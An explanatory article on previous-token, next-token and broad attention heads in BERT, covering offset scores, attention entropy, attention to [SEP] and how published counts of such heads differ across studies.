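# Previous-token, next-token and broad averaging heads in BERT

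## BERT, attention heads and the two measures used to describe them

Previous-token heads, next-token heads and broad heads are three kinds of attention head in BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. An attention head is a component that updates the internal representation of each word with information from the words of the input, in proportions that sum to 1. In the sentence "Dogs chase cats", a previous-token head updates "chase" mostly with information from "dogs", and a next-token head mostly with information from "cats". A broad head uses a little from every word, so its output is close to a plain average over the sentence. Previous-token and next-token heads behave this way at nearly every word, whatever the words are, so they are also called positional or fixed-offset heads.

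BERT is small by present standards, but much of what researchers know about such heads comes from it. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) still described it as the model used most by interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs.

### The model and its training

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built BERT in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in total, and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads each, 384 in total, and 340 million parameters.

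Text enters the model as tokens, from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. A common word is usually one token, but "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less", so the token before "less" is the first part of the same word. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) report in *What Does BERT Look At?* that about 8% of the words in their data split into several tokens. BERT also adds two delimiter tokens, [CLS] at the start of the input and [SEP] at the end of each segment. "Dogs chase cats" therefore has five tokens: [CLS], dogs, chase, cats, [SEP].

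Each token starts out as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its segment and one for its absolute position. Each of the 512 positions has its own vector, and nothing in this scheme marks positions 57 and 58 as neighbours. A head that attends to the previous token has to derive which positions are adjacent from their separate vectors.

BERT's designers could have used fixed position vectors instead. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer architecture that BERT uses, built them from sine and cosine waves. Vaswani and colleagues guessed that this would help a model learn to attend by relative position, because the pattern for a position *k* places further on is a linear function of the pattern for the current one. They also tried learned position vectors, and translation quality was nearly identical.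 So the fixed patterns do not seem to have been necessary, at least for translation.

BERT's position vectors past position 128 got a tenth as many training steps as the earlier ones. Devlin and colleagues used inputs of 128 tokens for the first 90% of the million steps and inputs of 512 tokens for the rest.

BERT was trained on two tasks. In the masked-word task, a program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to recover the originals. The program replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. A random replacement might turn "my dog is hairy" into "my dog is apple". The input doesn't reliably show which tokens the model will have to predict, so the model needs a usable representation of every token. In the next-sentence task, the input holds two stretches of text, and the model uses its final vector at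 [CLS] to predict whether the second followed the first in the source, as it did in half of the examples.

In BERT, every token can attend to every other token, whether to its left or its right. In the GPT models, which predict text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Both kinds of model can therefore have previous-token heads, but only BERT can have next-token heads.

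### What a head adds, and where

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token as having a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the input embedding. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back in. The heads in a layer work in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues had described them as one block, whose outputs the model joins end to end and multiplies by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and summing the results.

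The same algebra splits a head into two parts. One determines which tokens the head takes information from, and the other determines what information it takes and in what form it writes the result. The name "previous-token head" describes only the first part, so two heads with that name can copy quite different information from the preceding token.

Elhage and colleagues wrote about left-to-right models and left out layer normalisation, a step that rescales the running vector. BERT follows the original Transformer and normalises after each addition, so later layers receive earlier contributions rescaled. Within one layer, the heads' contributions still add exactly.

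### From queries and keys to a row of weights

Let $x_i$ be the vector of token $i$ at the input of a layer. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each 64 numbers long in BERT. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ give an attention logit:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad d_k = 64$$

The softmax function turns the logits of token $i$ into attention weights, and the weights mix the values into the head's output:

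$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ (here 8) keeps the logits from getting too large. If the components of queries and keys are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes and training stalls.

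A token's attention weights depend only on the differences between its logits, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose one token out of five gets a weight of 0.80 and the other four get 0.05 each. The largest weight is 16 times each of the others, so its logit is higher by ln 16, or about 2.8. In an input of 128 tokens, a weight of 0.80 requires a logit about 6.2 higher than the other 127, if those tokens share the remaining weight evenly. A broad head needs nearly equal logits across the whole input.

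An attention map is the table of attention weights for one head and one input. Row $i$ shows how token $i$ divides its attention, column $j$ shows what token $j$ receives, and each row sums to 1. A previous-token head produces a bright line one step to the left of the main diagonal, and a next-token head produces one a step to the right. A broad head produces an even grey, and a head that attends mostly to [SEP] produces a vertical stripe. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) gives clear examples of two of these patterns in GPT-2 small, a left-to-right model. One head attends to the previous token, and another, in the first layer, spreads its weight about evenly over all earlier tokens.

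### The offset score

The offset score of a head is the mean weight on the token at offset $d$:

$$S_d = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i} \alpha_{i,\,i+d}$$

The sum runs over the $N_d$ tokens, across all inputs studied, that have another token at that offset. $S_{-1}$ is high for a previous-token head and $S_{+1}$ for a next-token head. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 128 tokens scores 1/128, or about 0.008, at every offset.

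In the five-token example, four tokens have a predecessor. If a head gives those predecessors weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, then $S_{-1}$ is 3.0/4 = 0.75. Dividing by five would give 0.60, because it would count [CLS], which has no predecessor. With 128 tokens, the choice of divisor hardly matters for direct neighbours, but it matters a lot at a distance of 100, because only 28 tokens have another token that far back. Pascual and colleagues therefore divided by the number of occurrences when they plotted BERT's attention at every relative position, over 1,800 short texts. Clark and colleagues averaged over 1,000 segments of Wikipedia, and nine of BERT-base's 144 heads scored above 0.5 for either the previous or the next token.

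Different heads can have the same mean score, though. A head would score 0.5 if it always put half its weight on the previous token, but also if it put all its weight there for half the words, depending on what they are. The second would not be a fixed-offset head in the strict sense. Vig and Belinkov checked for this with attention variability, which measures how far each weight strays from its average over many inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their previous-token head in GPT-2 scored 0.004, the lowest in the model. The same head also matched grammatical dependency links better than any other head (a share of 0.42), apparently because adjacent words in their corpus have such a link 42% of the time, so a head that follows position alone can appear to follow syntax.

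### Attention entropy and the effective number of tokens

The entropy of one token's attention weights is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

$H$ is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when a single token gets all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when *n* tokens share the weight evenly. For 128 tokens, the maximum is ln 128 ≈ 4.85 nats.

Entropy in nats is hard to picture, but its exponential, exp(*H*), gives the effective number of tokens attended to. An entropy of 4.85 nats, for example, corresponds to 128 tokens. Ecologists do the same with species. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) describes this effective number as the number of types in an imaginary, perfectly balanced collection that stands in for the real one.

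In a made-up previous-token head, the row of weights from "chase" has 0.80 on "dogs" and 0.05 each on [CLS], "chase", "cats" and [SEP]. The row contributes 0.80 to the head's score for offset -1 and 0.05 to its score for offset +1. The large weight adds 0.80 × 0.223 = 0.179 to the row's entropy, and the four small weights add 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.150 each, or 0.599 together. The total is 0.78 nats, and exp(0.78) is about 2.2 tokens. The table compares this row with three others, also made up.

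| Main target of the weights from "chase" | [CLS] | dogs | chase | cats | [SEP] | *H* (nats) | exp(*H*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| Next token | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| [SEP] | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| None (broad) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.58 | 4.9 |

Entropy measures how concentrated the attention weights are, regardless of where they fall, so distinguishing a previous-token head from one that attends to [SEP] requires the offset score.

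Entropy is also sensitive to a long tail of small weights. In the worked row, the four minor tokens hold a fifth of the weight but account for about three quarters of the entropy. The effect is much stronger with 128 tokens. A row with 0.80 on the previous token and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of 1.47 nats, or 4.3 effective tokens. With 0.50 on the previous token, the entropy rises to 3.12 nats, or 22.5 effective tokens. A head can therefore put half its weight on one neighbour and still look fairly broad when measured by entropy.

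Other definitions of the effective number are less sensitive to the tail. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) describes the whole family, in which exp(*H*) has order 1. The order-2 definition is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. For the worked row, it gives 1.5, while exp(*H*) gives 2.2.

The entropy of a head is calculated for each row and then averaged over many rows. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, warns against averaging the attention maps first and taking the entropy afterwards. Averaging first never lowers the entropy, and it can make focused heads look broad. If a head puts all its weight on "dogs" in one input and all of it on the fourth token in the next, each row has an entropy of 0, but the averaged row is split in half and has an entropy of ln 2.

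Entropy figures from different papers are not always comparable, either. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, so that it runs from 0 to 1 whatever the input length. That maximum is ln *n* for every row of an *n*-token input in BERT, but it changes from row to row in a left-to-right model, where the third token, for example, can attend to only three tokens. Vig and Belinkov excluded GPT-2's first token, because it received 57% of the attention on average, and rescaled the remaining weights before computing entropy.

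### Reading and effect

Attention weights, head counts and entropies describe where heads attend, but not how the heads' outputs affect the model's prediction. Ablation, which removes or replaces a head in a trained model, gives evidence about that effect.

Part of the gap lies in the values. A weight of 0.80 on a short value vector can add less to the output than a weight of 0.05 on a very long one. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, included the lengths of the transformed vectors in an analysis of BERT and concluded that the special tokens, which earlier studies had found to draw a lot of attention, contribute little. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to length. They measure the contribution of token $j$ to the output at token $i$ as

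$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the value after the head's output matrix and $o_i$ is now the output in that same space. The contributions sum to 1, as attention weights do, but one of them can be negative, when a token pulls against the overall result. In four left-to-right models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they zeroed the values of the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest and recorded how much prediction suffered. Raw attention weights gave the poorest ranking. The experiment did not include BERT, but the algebra carries over, and it probably matters most for broad heads: when the weights are nearly level, the lengths and directions of the values decide which words dominate the "average".

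Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. By layer 8, the vector at "dogs" already contains information from the rest of the sentence, and a head that attends to it picks up that information too. Pascual and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each token contributes to a head's output. When they measured contributions from the vectors entering the head's own layer, the estimates had a correlation above 0.85 with the attention weights for 90% of heads. When they measured contributions from the original input words, the correlation fell below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and its median was below 0.25 in the last four. Saying that a deep head attends to the previous token therefore describes what it does within its layer, but doesn't reliably show which words shaped its output.

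Even a sharply focused head may be unnecessary for the prediction. The 2026 study found two heads in the first layer of TabPFN with almost the same low entropy, around 0.22 on the scale from 0 to 1. Ablating one had the largest effect in the experiment, and ablating the other had almost none.

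## How many BERT heads attend to the previous or next token

Clark and colleagues found nine heads with a score above 0.5, or 6% of the heads in BERT-base. Researchers who applied looser criteria to similar models counted either a quarter of the heads or nearly all of them.

### Heads above the 50% threshold

Jesse Vig's *Deconstructing BERT* gave an early description of both the next-token and previous-token patterns. Vig adapted a visualisation tool to BERT-base and gave the model two short sentences about buying strawberries. In one head, nearly all the attention from "i" went to "went", the next token. [SEP] instead attended mostly to [CLS], so the head seemed to work mainly within a sentence. The previous-token pattern was less distinct because some attention also went to other tokens, especially [SEP]. Vig compared interpreting such pictures to a Rorschach test and called his observations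 preliminary.

Clark and colleagues measured these patterns in 2019 on 1,000 Wikipedia segments, each containing two consecutive paragraphs with at most 128 tokens in total and no masked words. Most heads put little attention on the current token. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, one each in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8. Five put more than half on the next token, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6.

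These layer numbers start at 1, for the layer nearest the input. Vig counted from 0, so his next-token head, "layer 2, head 0", is the first head of the third layer. Clark and colleagues also found a next-token head in that layer. Six of the nine heads are in the first four layers, and none is in the last four.

The threshold is especially hard to pass in the middle of the model. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to [SEP], perhaps because heads attend there when their usual function doesn't apply. A head that gave [SEP] 55% of its weight and the previous token the other 45% would not be counted, even though it attended to no other word. The fixed-offset heads in layers 6, 7 and 8 pass the threshold despite the attention that goes to [SEP] in those layers.

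### Sorting attention maps by shape

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, classified whole attention maps by how they look. They used BERT-base after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, such as deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. They labelled about 400 maps by hand, each from one head on one input, and used five classes:

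- Vertical maps have stripes, mostly at [CLS] and [SEP].
- Diagonal maps have lines beside the main diagonal, from attention to the previous or next token.
- Vertical+diagonal maps mix the two.
- Block maps show attention that stays within one of the two sentences in the input.
- Heterogeneous maps are all the others, which vary a lot with the input and have no distinct structure.

The researchers then trained a convolutional neural network, a common kind of image classifier, on the labelled maps. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86. They ran it on up to 1,000 examples from each of seven tasks.

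The resulting percentages are shares of maps and don't convert directly into a number of heads, because one head can produce a diagonal map for one input and a heterogeneous map for another. The diagonal class also combines previous-token and next-token attention.

The share of heterogeneous maps ranged from 32% on a paraphrase task to 61% on a duplicate-question task. Kovaleva and colleagues treated this share as an upper bound on how many heads might capture interesting linguistic structure. They reasoned that the other four shapes mostly follow from position, delimiters or sentence boundaries, so a head that tracks grammar or meaning should produce heterogeneous maps. But a head whose weights vary from input to input for no linguistic reason also produces heterogeneous maps.

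Some linguistic heads may also fall outside the bound. When Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, the candidates had diagonal attention maps. They attributed this to English word order, which often places related words side by side. If one of those heads does track subjects, the heterogeneous share does not include it. The bound is therefore reliable only for structure that goes beyond adjacency, which is how they stated it.

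A year later, Rogers and Rumshisky returned to these classes with Prasanna in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020). They trained a new classifier on the 400 labelled maps, which reached an F1 score of 0.81. They also labelled 600 maps in which they had multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, and a second classifier scored 0.74 on those. The weighted maps included a larger share of diagonal maps and a smaller share of vertical+diagonal ones. Delimiter tokens have short vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues had found, so the weighting weakens the vertical stripes and leaves the diagonal. Some heads with mixed maps therefore probably take most of their output from neighbouring tokens, even though much of their raw attention goes to [SEP].

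Prasanna and colleagues also found that fine-tuning hardly changed the proportion in each class, so the earlier percentages are probably about right for BERT before fine-tuning as well.

### Why the counts differ

Two other studies found far more diagonal heads than nine in 144. Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, clustered the 384 heads of BERT-large by how far away they attend and put 25.56% of them in a diagonal cluster. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, averaged each head's attention map over many inputs, included attention to the token itself, and saw a diagonal in about 90% of the maps of RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same type.

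The models differ, which may explain part of the gap, but the criteria differ so much that this alone could produce most of it.

Averaging attention maps across inputs makes even a faint diagonal stand out. If a head always gives 10% of its weight to the previous token and the other 90% to words selected by content, whose positions vary between inputs, the averaged map for 50-token inputs has about 0.10 along the diagonal and 0.018 everywhere else. The diagonal is then more than five times as bright as its surroundings.

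Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, complained that every study used its own criterion, and proposed one score for all types of head. For each type, they list the set $S$ of tokens that such a head should attend to. For a local head, these are the tokens within a distance of about 2, so five tokens including the current one. The score, which they call the sieve bias, compares the mean weight on those tokens with the mean weight on all $n$ tokens of the input:

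$$\beta_i = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{n}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\alpha_{ij}$$

Pande and colleagues count a head as local if its mean score over 1,000 inputs is significantly above 3, where a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. The significance test matters because scores vary widely between inputs. One head had a mean above 3 but didn't qualify because the difference wasn't statistically significant.

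A threshold of 3 is lenient when inputs are long. With 128 tokens, a head passes if it puts a total of about 12% of its weight (3 × 5/128) on the five nearest tokens. With 30 tokens, it needs 50%, so the same head could pass on long texts and fail on short ones.

Voita and colleagues used another rule in their 2019 study of translation models. According to Pande and colleagues, it classifies a head as local if its largest weight falls on an adjacent token in at least 90% of cases, whatever the size of that weight.

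The table applies four criteria to four made-up heads with 128-token inputs.

| Where the weight goes | Over half on one neighbour, on average | Largest weight on a neighbour in 90% of cases | Sieve bias above 3 for the five nearest tokens | Diagonal in the averaged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 on the previous token, the rest spread evenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.30 on the previous token, the rest spread evenly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
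| All on the previous token for 60% of tokens, all on [SEP] for the others | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.05 on the token itself, 0.025 on each of the two tokens on either side, the rest spread evenly | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The 50% threshold would also exclude a head that puts 0.40 of its attention on each of the two neighbouring tokens. The nine heads counted are therefore those that put most of their attention on one neighbouring position, and nine is the best available figure for fixed-offset heads in the strict sense. The 90% figure mostly shows that nearly every head in RoBERTa-base has some bias toward nearby tokens.

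### Position or grammar

A fixed-offset head can appear to follow grammar, as the previous-token head in GPT-2 did. Clark and colleagues measured how often position alone identifies the right word for individual grammatical relations. They used sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* in which annotators had linked each word to the word that governs it, such as "the" to "market" in "the market". For each attention head, they took the word with the largest weight as the head's prediction, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP]. They compared these predictions with those of a rule that always picks the word at one fixed offset, using the best offset for each relation.

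The table shows six of the relations. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the smallest share of the exceptions (cases where the fixed-offset rule fails) that the attention head must get right to reach its accuracy.

| Relation | Example | Best offset | Fixed-offset rule | Best attention head | Exceptions right, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun modifier | "stock" → "market" in "stock market" | +1 | 70.2% | 70.4% | 1% |
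| Preposition | "in" → "lives" in "lives in" | -1 | 61.8% | 66.7% | 13% |
| Adjective | "red" → "car" in "red car" | +1 | 68.3% | 75.6% | 23% |
| Direct object | "cats" → "chase" in "chase the cats" | -2 | 40.0% | 86.8% | 78% |
| Determiner | "the" → "market" in "the market" | +1 | 51.7% | 94.3% | 88% |
| Verb particle | "up" → "gave" in "gave up" | -1 | 91.4% | 99.1% | 90% |

For determiners, the rule of always picking the next word fails in 48.3% of cases, while the head fails in only 5.7%. Even if all the head's errors fell among the cases where the rule fails, the head would still find the right noun in 88% of them (42.6 of the 48.3 percentage points). It must be responding to something besides position, because the noun is one word after "the" in "the market" but three words after it in "the volatile stock market".

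For noun modifiers, the head and the rule have practically the same accuracy. A pure next-token head would score 70.2% on noun modifiers and 68.3% on adjectives with no sensitivity to grammar, and without the baseline it would look like a head for noun phrases. The BERT head's noun-modifier score alone is therefore no evidence that it is sensitive to grammar. The near-tie doesn't prove that it follows position either, since it could miss some adjacent words and find some distant ones. In fact, the same head, the tenth in layer 4, is also the best one for passive auxiliaries ("was" in "was sold"), where it scores 82.5% against 40.5% for the rule, and none of the five next-token heads is in layer 4.

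A small margin can also be misleading. For verb particles, the head beats the rule by only 7.7 points, but the largest possible gain is 8.6. The head finds the verb in at least 90% of the cases the rule gets wrong, such as "gave it up".

Pande and colleagues, using their own score, also found that many syntactic heads are local. They pre-trained a BERT-base model and fine-tuned it on four tasks. Between 42.1% and 88.8% of syntactic heads were also local, depending on the task, with a mean of 70.9%. Heads for subjects overlapped mostly with heads that attend forwards, and heads for direct objects with heads that attend backwards, as expected from English word order. Some of this overlap comes from defining local heads by a five-token window, which often contains a word's grammatical partner.

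A more direct control is to remove neighbouring pairs from the test, as Kovaleva and colleagues did with FrameNet, a database that marks the roles words play in a described situation, such as the buyer and the goods in a sale. They dropped every sentence in which the linked words were less than two tokens apart, which left 473. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with average weights of 0.201 and 0.209 on the linked pairs. These weights are modest, but attention to direct neighbours can't explain them.

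No single head seems to cover grammar as a whole. The best head in the study by Clark and colleagues found the governing word in 34.5% of cases across all relations, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) reached a similar conclusion for BERT and RoBERTa in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* Some heads clearly beat the baselines on individual relations, but none recovered whole sentence structures significantly better than a trivial baseline.

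### Past and future tokens by layer

Pascual and colleagues made histograms of attention by relative position using the 1,800 short texts from MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from the other. They kept only inputs of up to 64 tokens. In the early layers, heads attended more to past tokens than to future ones, and three heads in layer 2 gave almost no attention to future tokens. The balance soon shifted, and in the later layers most heads attended more to future tokens.

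Each layer was summarised by its centre of mass, the attention-weighted average of relative position. The same shift appeared in German and Arabic versions of BERT. Arabic is written from right to left, but the text entered the model as a left-to-right sequence like the others.

Pascual and colleagues suggested that BERT, like a human reader, tends to process language from left to right. Attention to special tokens could explain at least part of the shift. Attention to [CLS], at the start of the input, counts as attention to the past, and attention to the final [SEP], at the end, counts as attention to the future. Clark and colleagues and Kovaleva and colleagues both found that early layers attend a lot to [CLS] and later ones to [SEP]. The description of the histograms doesn't mention leaving these tokens out. If they are included, a move from [CLS] to [SEP] would look like a move from past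 to future in any language.

The nine fixed-offset heads don't follow the trend. The next-token heads come earlier, in layer 2.8 on average, compared with layer 5.25 for the previous-token heads. This is compatible with the histograms, because the centre of mass depends heavily on distant tokens and is therefore a poor guide to where fixed-offset heads are. A pure next-token head has a centre of mass of +1. A head that gives 10% of its weight to a token 30 places back and the rest to the current token has a centre of mass of -3, which cancels out three next-token heads.

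### What a layer-7 head takes from the previous token

Two of the four previous-token heads are in layers 7 and 8, where attention weights no longer closely match the contributions of the original words. Pascual and colleagues' gradient estimates measure how strongly a head's output responds to small changes in each token's starting vector.

Measured this way, the bias towards past or future tokens largely evens out after layer 4. The early layers fill each token's vector with context from earlier words. When a later head attends to a future token, it also takes in that earlier context. The diagonal lines of individual heads fade too, although nearby words still tend to contribute the most. Block patterns last longer than diagonals but also disappear after layer 4.

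In "Dogs chase cats", a previous-token head in layer 7 attends from "cats" to the vector at "chase". If a head in layer 2 has already copied information about "dogs" into that vector, the layer-7 head passes it on to "cats", two positions after "dogs". The name "previous-token head" is correct if "token" means a position in the input rather than the word originally at that position.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, applied the same kind of gradient measure to BERT-base on 408 sentence pairs. The contribution of a token's own word fell with every layer but typically remained the largest from any single word. They could also recover many of the original words from the later vectors with a trained mapping, though less reliably towards the end of the model. A layer-7 previous-token head therefore probably passes on more from the previous word than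 from any other word, though the other words combined may contribute more. The survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that patterns in individual heads don't give a full picture of a model with many layers.

Brunner and colleagues raised a further problem with the attention weights themselves. Each head in BERT mixes value vectors of 64 numbers. With more than 64 tokens, some of these vectors are combinations of others, so different weights can produce exactly the same output. For an input of 128 tokens, there are at least 63 independent ways to change a row of weights without changing the output or the row's sum of 1. Pascual and colleagues therefore limited their inputs to 64 tokens, whereas the Wikipedia segments used for the count of nine had up to 128.

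The problem is smaller for sharply focused heads. Weights can't be negative, so when a row puts nearly all its weight on the previous token, its other weights can hardly decrease. The weights can change more in a head just above the 50% threshold, and more still in a broad head, which puts some weight on every token.

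## Broad heads and how attention entropy varies by layer

BERT-base has its broadest heads in the first layer. Clark and colleagues found them by averaging each head's attention entropy over the same Wikipedia segments they had used to count nine fixed-offset heads. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention very widely, typically giving no single word more than 10% of it. Clark and colleagues described such a head's output as roughly a bag of vectors, a blend of the whole input in which no word stands out.

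Heads within the 10% limit can still be quite different. The most concentrated row of attention weights the limit allows puts 0.10 on each of ten tokens, which gives an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A uniform row over 128 tokens has an entropy of 4.85 nats. A head that is broad in this sense can therefore have between 10 and 128 effective tokens.

The first layer also contains one of the five next-token heads, so not all of its heads are broad. By the end of layer 1, each token has therefore received some information mainly from the next token and some from the input as a whole.

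Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, also described dispersed attention in the first layers of a 12-layer BERT with 128-token inputs. Attention lay closer to the diagonal around the middle layers and fell mostly on full stops and commas in the last layers. They based this description on how the attention maps looked, so it supports the entropy results only loosely.

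### Attention from [CLS] in the last layer

Clark and colleagues repeated the measurement using only the attention weights from [CLS]. In most layers, the result was very close to the average over all tokens. In the last layer, however, the entropy from [CLS] was 3.89 nats (about 49 effective tokens), which is 80% of the maximum entropy for 128 tokens.

They explained this by next-sentence prediction. The task uses the final vector at [CLS], so it makes sense for the last layer to collect information from the whole input there. The training design supports this explanation. The masked-word task involves no prediction at [CLS], so next-sentence prediction is the only training task that uses the last layer's output there.

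But if this explanation is right, the broad attention should be absent, or at least weaker, in a model trained without next-sentence prediction. RoBERTa is an obvious model to test. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) notes that RoBERTa's developers dropped the task, and that the base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, like BERT-base. They also used much larger batches and learning rates, so those changes could explain a difference in entropy instead. ModernBERT, a 2024 encoder also trained without the task, differs from BERT in its architecture as well. No one seems to have published the entropy of attention from [CLS] in either model.

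Architecture alone can change how concentrated attention is. *RealFormer* (He, Ravula and colleagues, 2020) modified BERT by adding each layer's attention logits to those of the next layer before the softmax. When trained on the same two tasks as standard BERT, the modified models tended to have sparser attention.

*What BERT Based Language Models Learn in Spoken Transcripts* (2021) comes closest to a controlled test, comparing two versions of one RoBERTa-type model. One version was trained only to recover masked words, and its attention between sentences was low in every layer except the first. The other was trained further on next-sentence prediction, and its attention between sentences was higher, especially in the final layer.

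This fits the explanation, but attention between sentences is not the same as entropy. A head that sends all its attention to one word in the other sentence would score high on attention between sentences but have an entropy of 0. The comparison also doesn't isolate attention from [CLS], though it does make it likely that next-sentence prediction changes what the last layer does.

The last layer may attend broadly even without that particular task. *Opening the Black Box* (2023) applied a 12-layer pre-trained language model to non-language sequences and plotted the entropy of every head. The lowest values were mostly in layers 6 to 11, with the minimum in layer 6, while the final layer attended broadly. The paper suggests that the model has to combine all the tokens in the final layer to predict the answer. This is weak evidence because the plots cover only two sequences, but any task with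 a single answer for the whole input might have the same effect.

### Why entropy is low in the middle layers

In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to the two [SEP] tokens, which would get only 1.6% if attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens. Attention to [SEP] lowers a head's entropy even when the head doesn't favour any of the actual words.

Suppose a head gives a share $p$ of its weight to one [SEP] token. Let $H_{\text{rest}}$ be the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. The entropy of the whole row is then

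$$H = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

With $p$ = 0.60 and the remaining 0.40 spread evenly over 127 tokens, the first two terms add up to 0.67 nats and the last is 0.40 × 4.84 = 1.94. The total is 2.61 nats, or 13.6 effective tokens. Without [SEP], the same head would have 127 effective tokens, so its attention to [SEP] gives it the entropy of a much narrower head.

Clark and colleagues found that more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] goes to itself and the other [SEP]. This is evidence against the idea that [SEP] collects information about its segment for other heads to use, because [SEP] would then be expected to attend broadly to the segment.

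They proposed instead that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. In the tenth head of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Gradient measurements also support this, since from layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes in that attention have very little effect on the masked-word loss.

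A likely reason for the small effect is that the delimiter tokens have short vectors. For [SEP], Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of -0.69 between attention weight and vector length, so its vectors tended to be shorter where it received more attention. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only -0.06.

This use of special tokens doesn't seem to depend on next-sentence prediction. *What are you sinking?* (2025) examined BERT and a RoBERTa-type encoder, and in both, heads concentrated on different special tokens at different depths.

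### Entropy and offset as separate measures

Attention to [SEP] also explains how two heads can have the same offset score but very different entropies. The table shows four made-up rows of attention weights for a 128-token input. The last column gives the entropy as a fraction of its maximum, ln 128.

| Where the weight goes | Weight on previous token | *H* (nats) | exp(*H*) | *H* / ln 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
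| Half on the previous token, half on [SEP] | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Half on the previous token, the rest spread evenly | 0.50 | 3.12 | 22.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 on [SEP], the rest spread evenly | 0.003 | 2.61 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| Spread evenly over all tokens | 0.008 | 4.85 | 128 | 1.00 |

The first two rows give the previous token the same weight, but their entropies differ by 2.4 nats. An offset score doesn't show where the other half of the weight goes.

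The second and third rows show how entropy alone can misidentify broad heads. The second row puts half its weight on one neighbour, while the third gives every word the same weight. Yet the third has the lower entropy, so a ranking by entropy would make the neighbour-focused head look broader. Removing [SEP] and rescaling the weights reverses the order, because the third row's entropy rises to 4.84 nats while the second's stays at about 3.11.

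Entropy ignores position, which is useful for some purposes. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses entropy to look for attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of the input's content. In left-to-right models, the sink is usually the first token. If a change in architecture moved the sink to another position, the weight on the first token would drop, but the entropy would stay near 0.

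### Input length and averaging

Normalised entropy, *H* / ln *n*, is 1 for a perfectly even head at any input length, but lower values are harder to compare across input lengths because a normalised entropy of $h$ corresponds to $n^h$ effective tokens. A value of 0.5 corresponds to the square root of the input length, which is about 11 effective tokens out of 128 or 55 out of 3,000.

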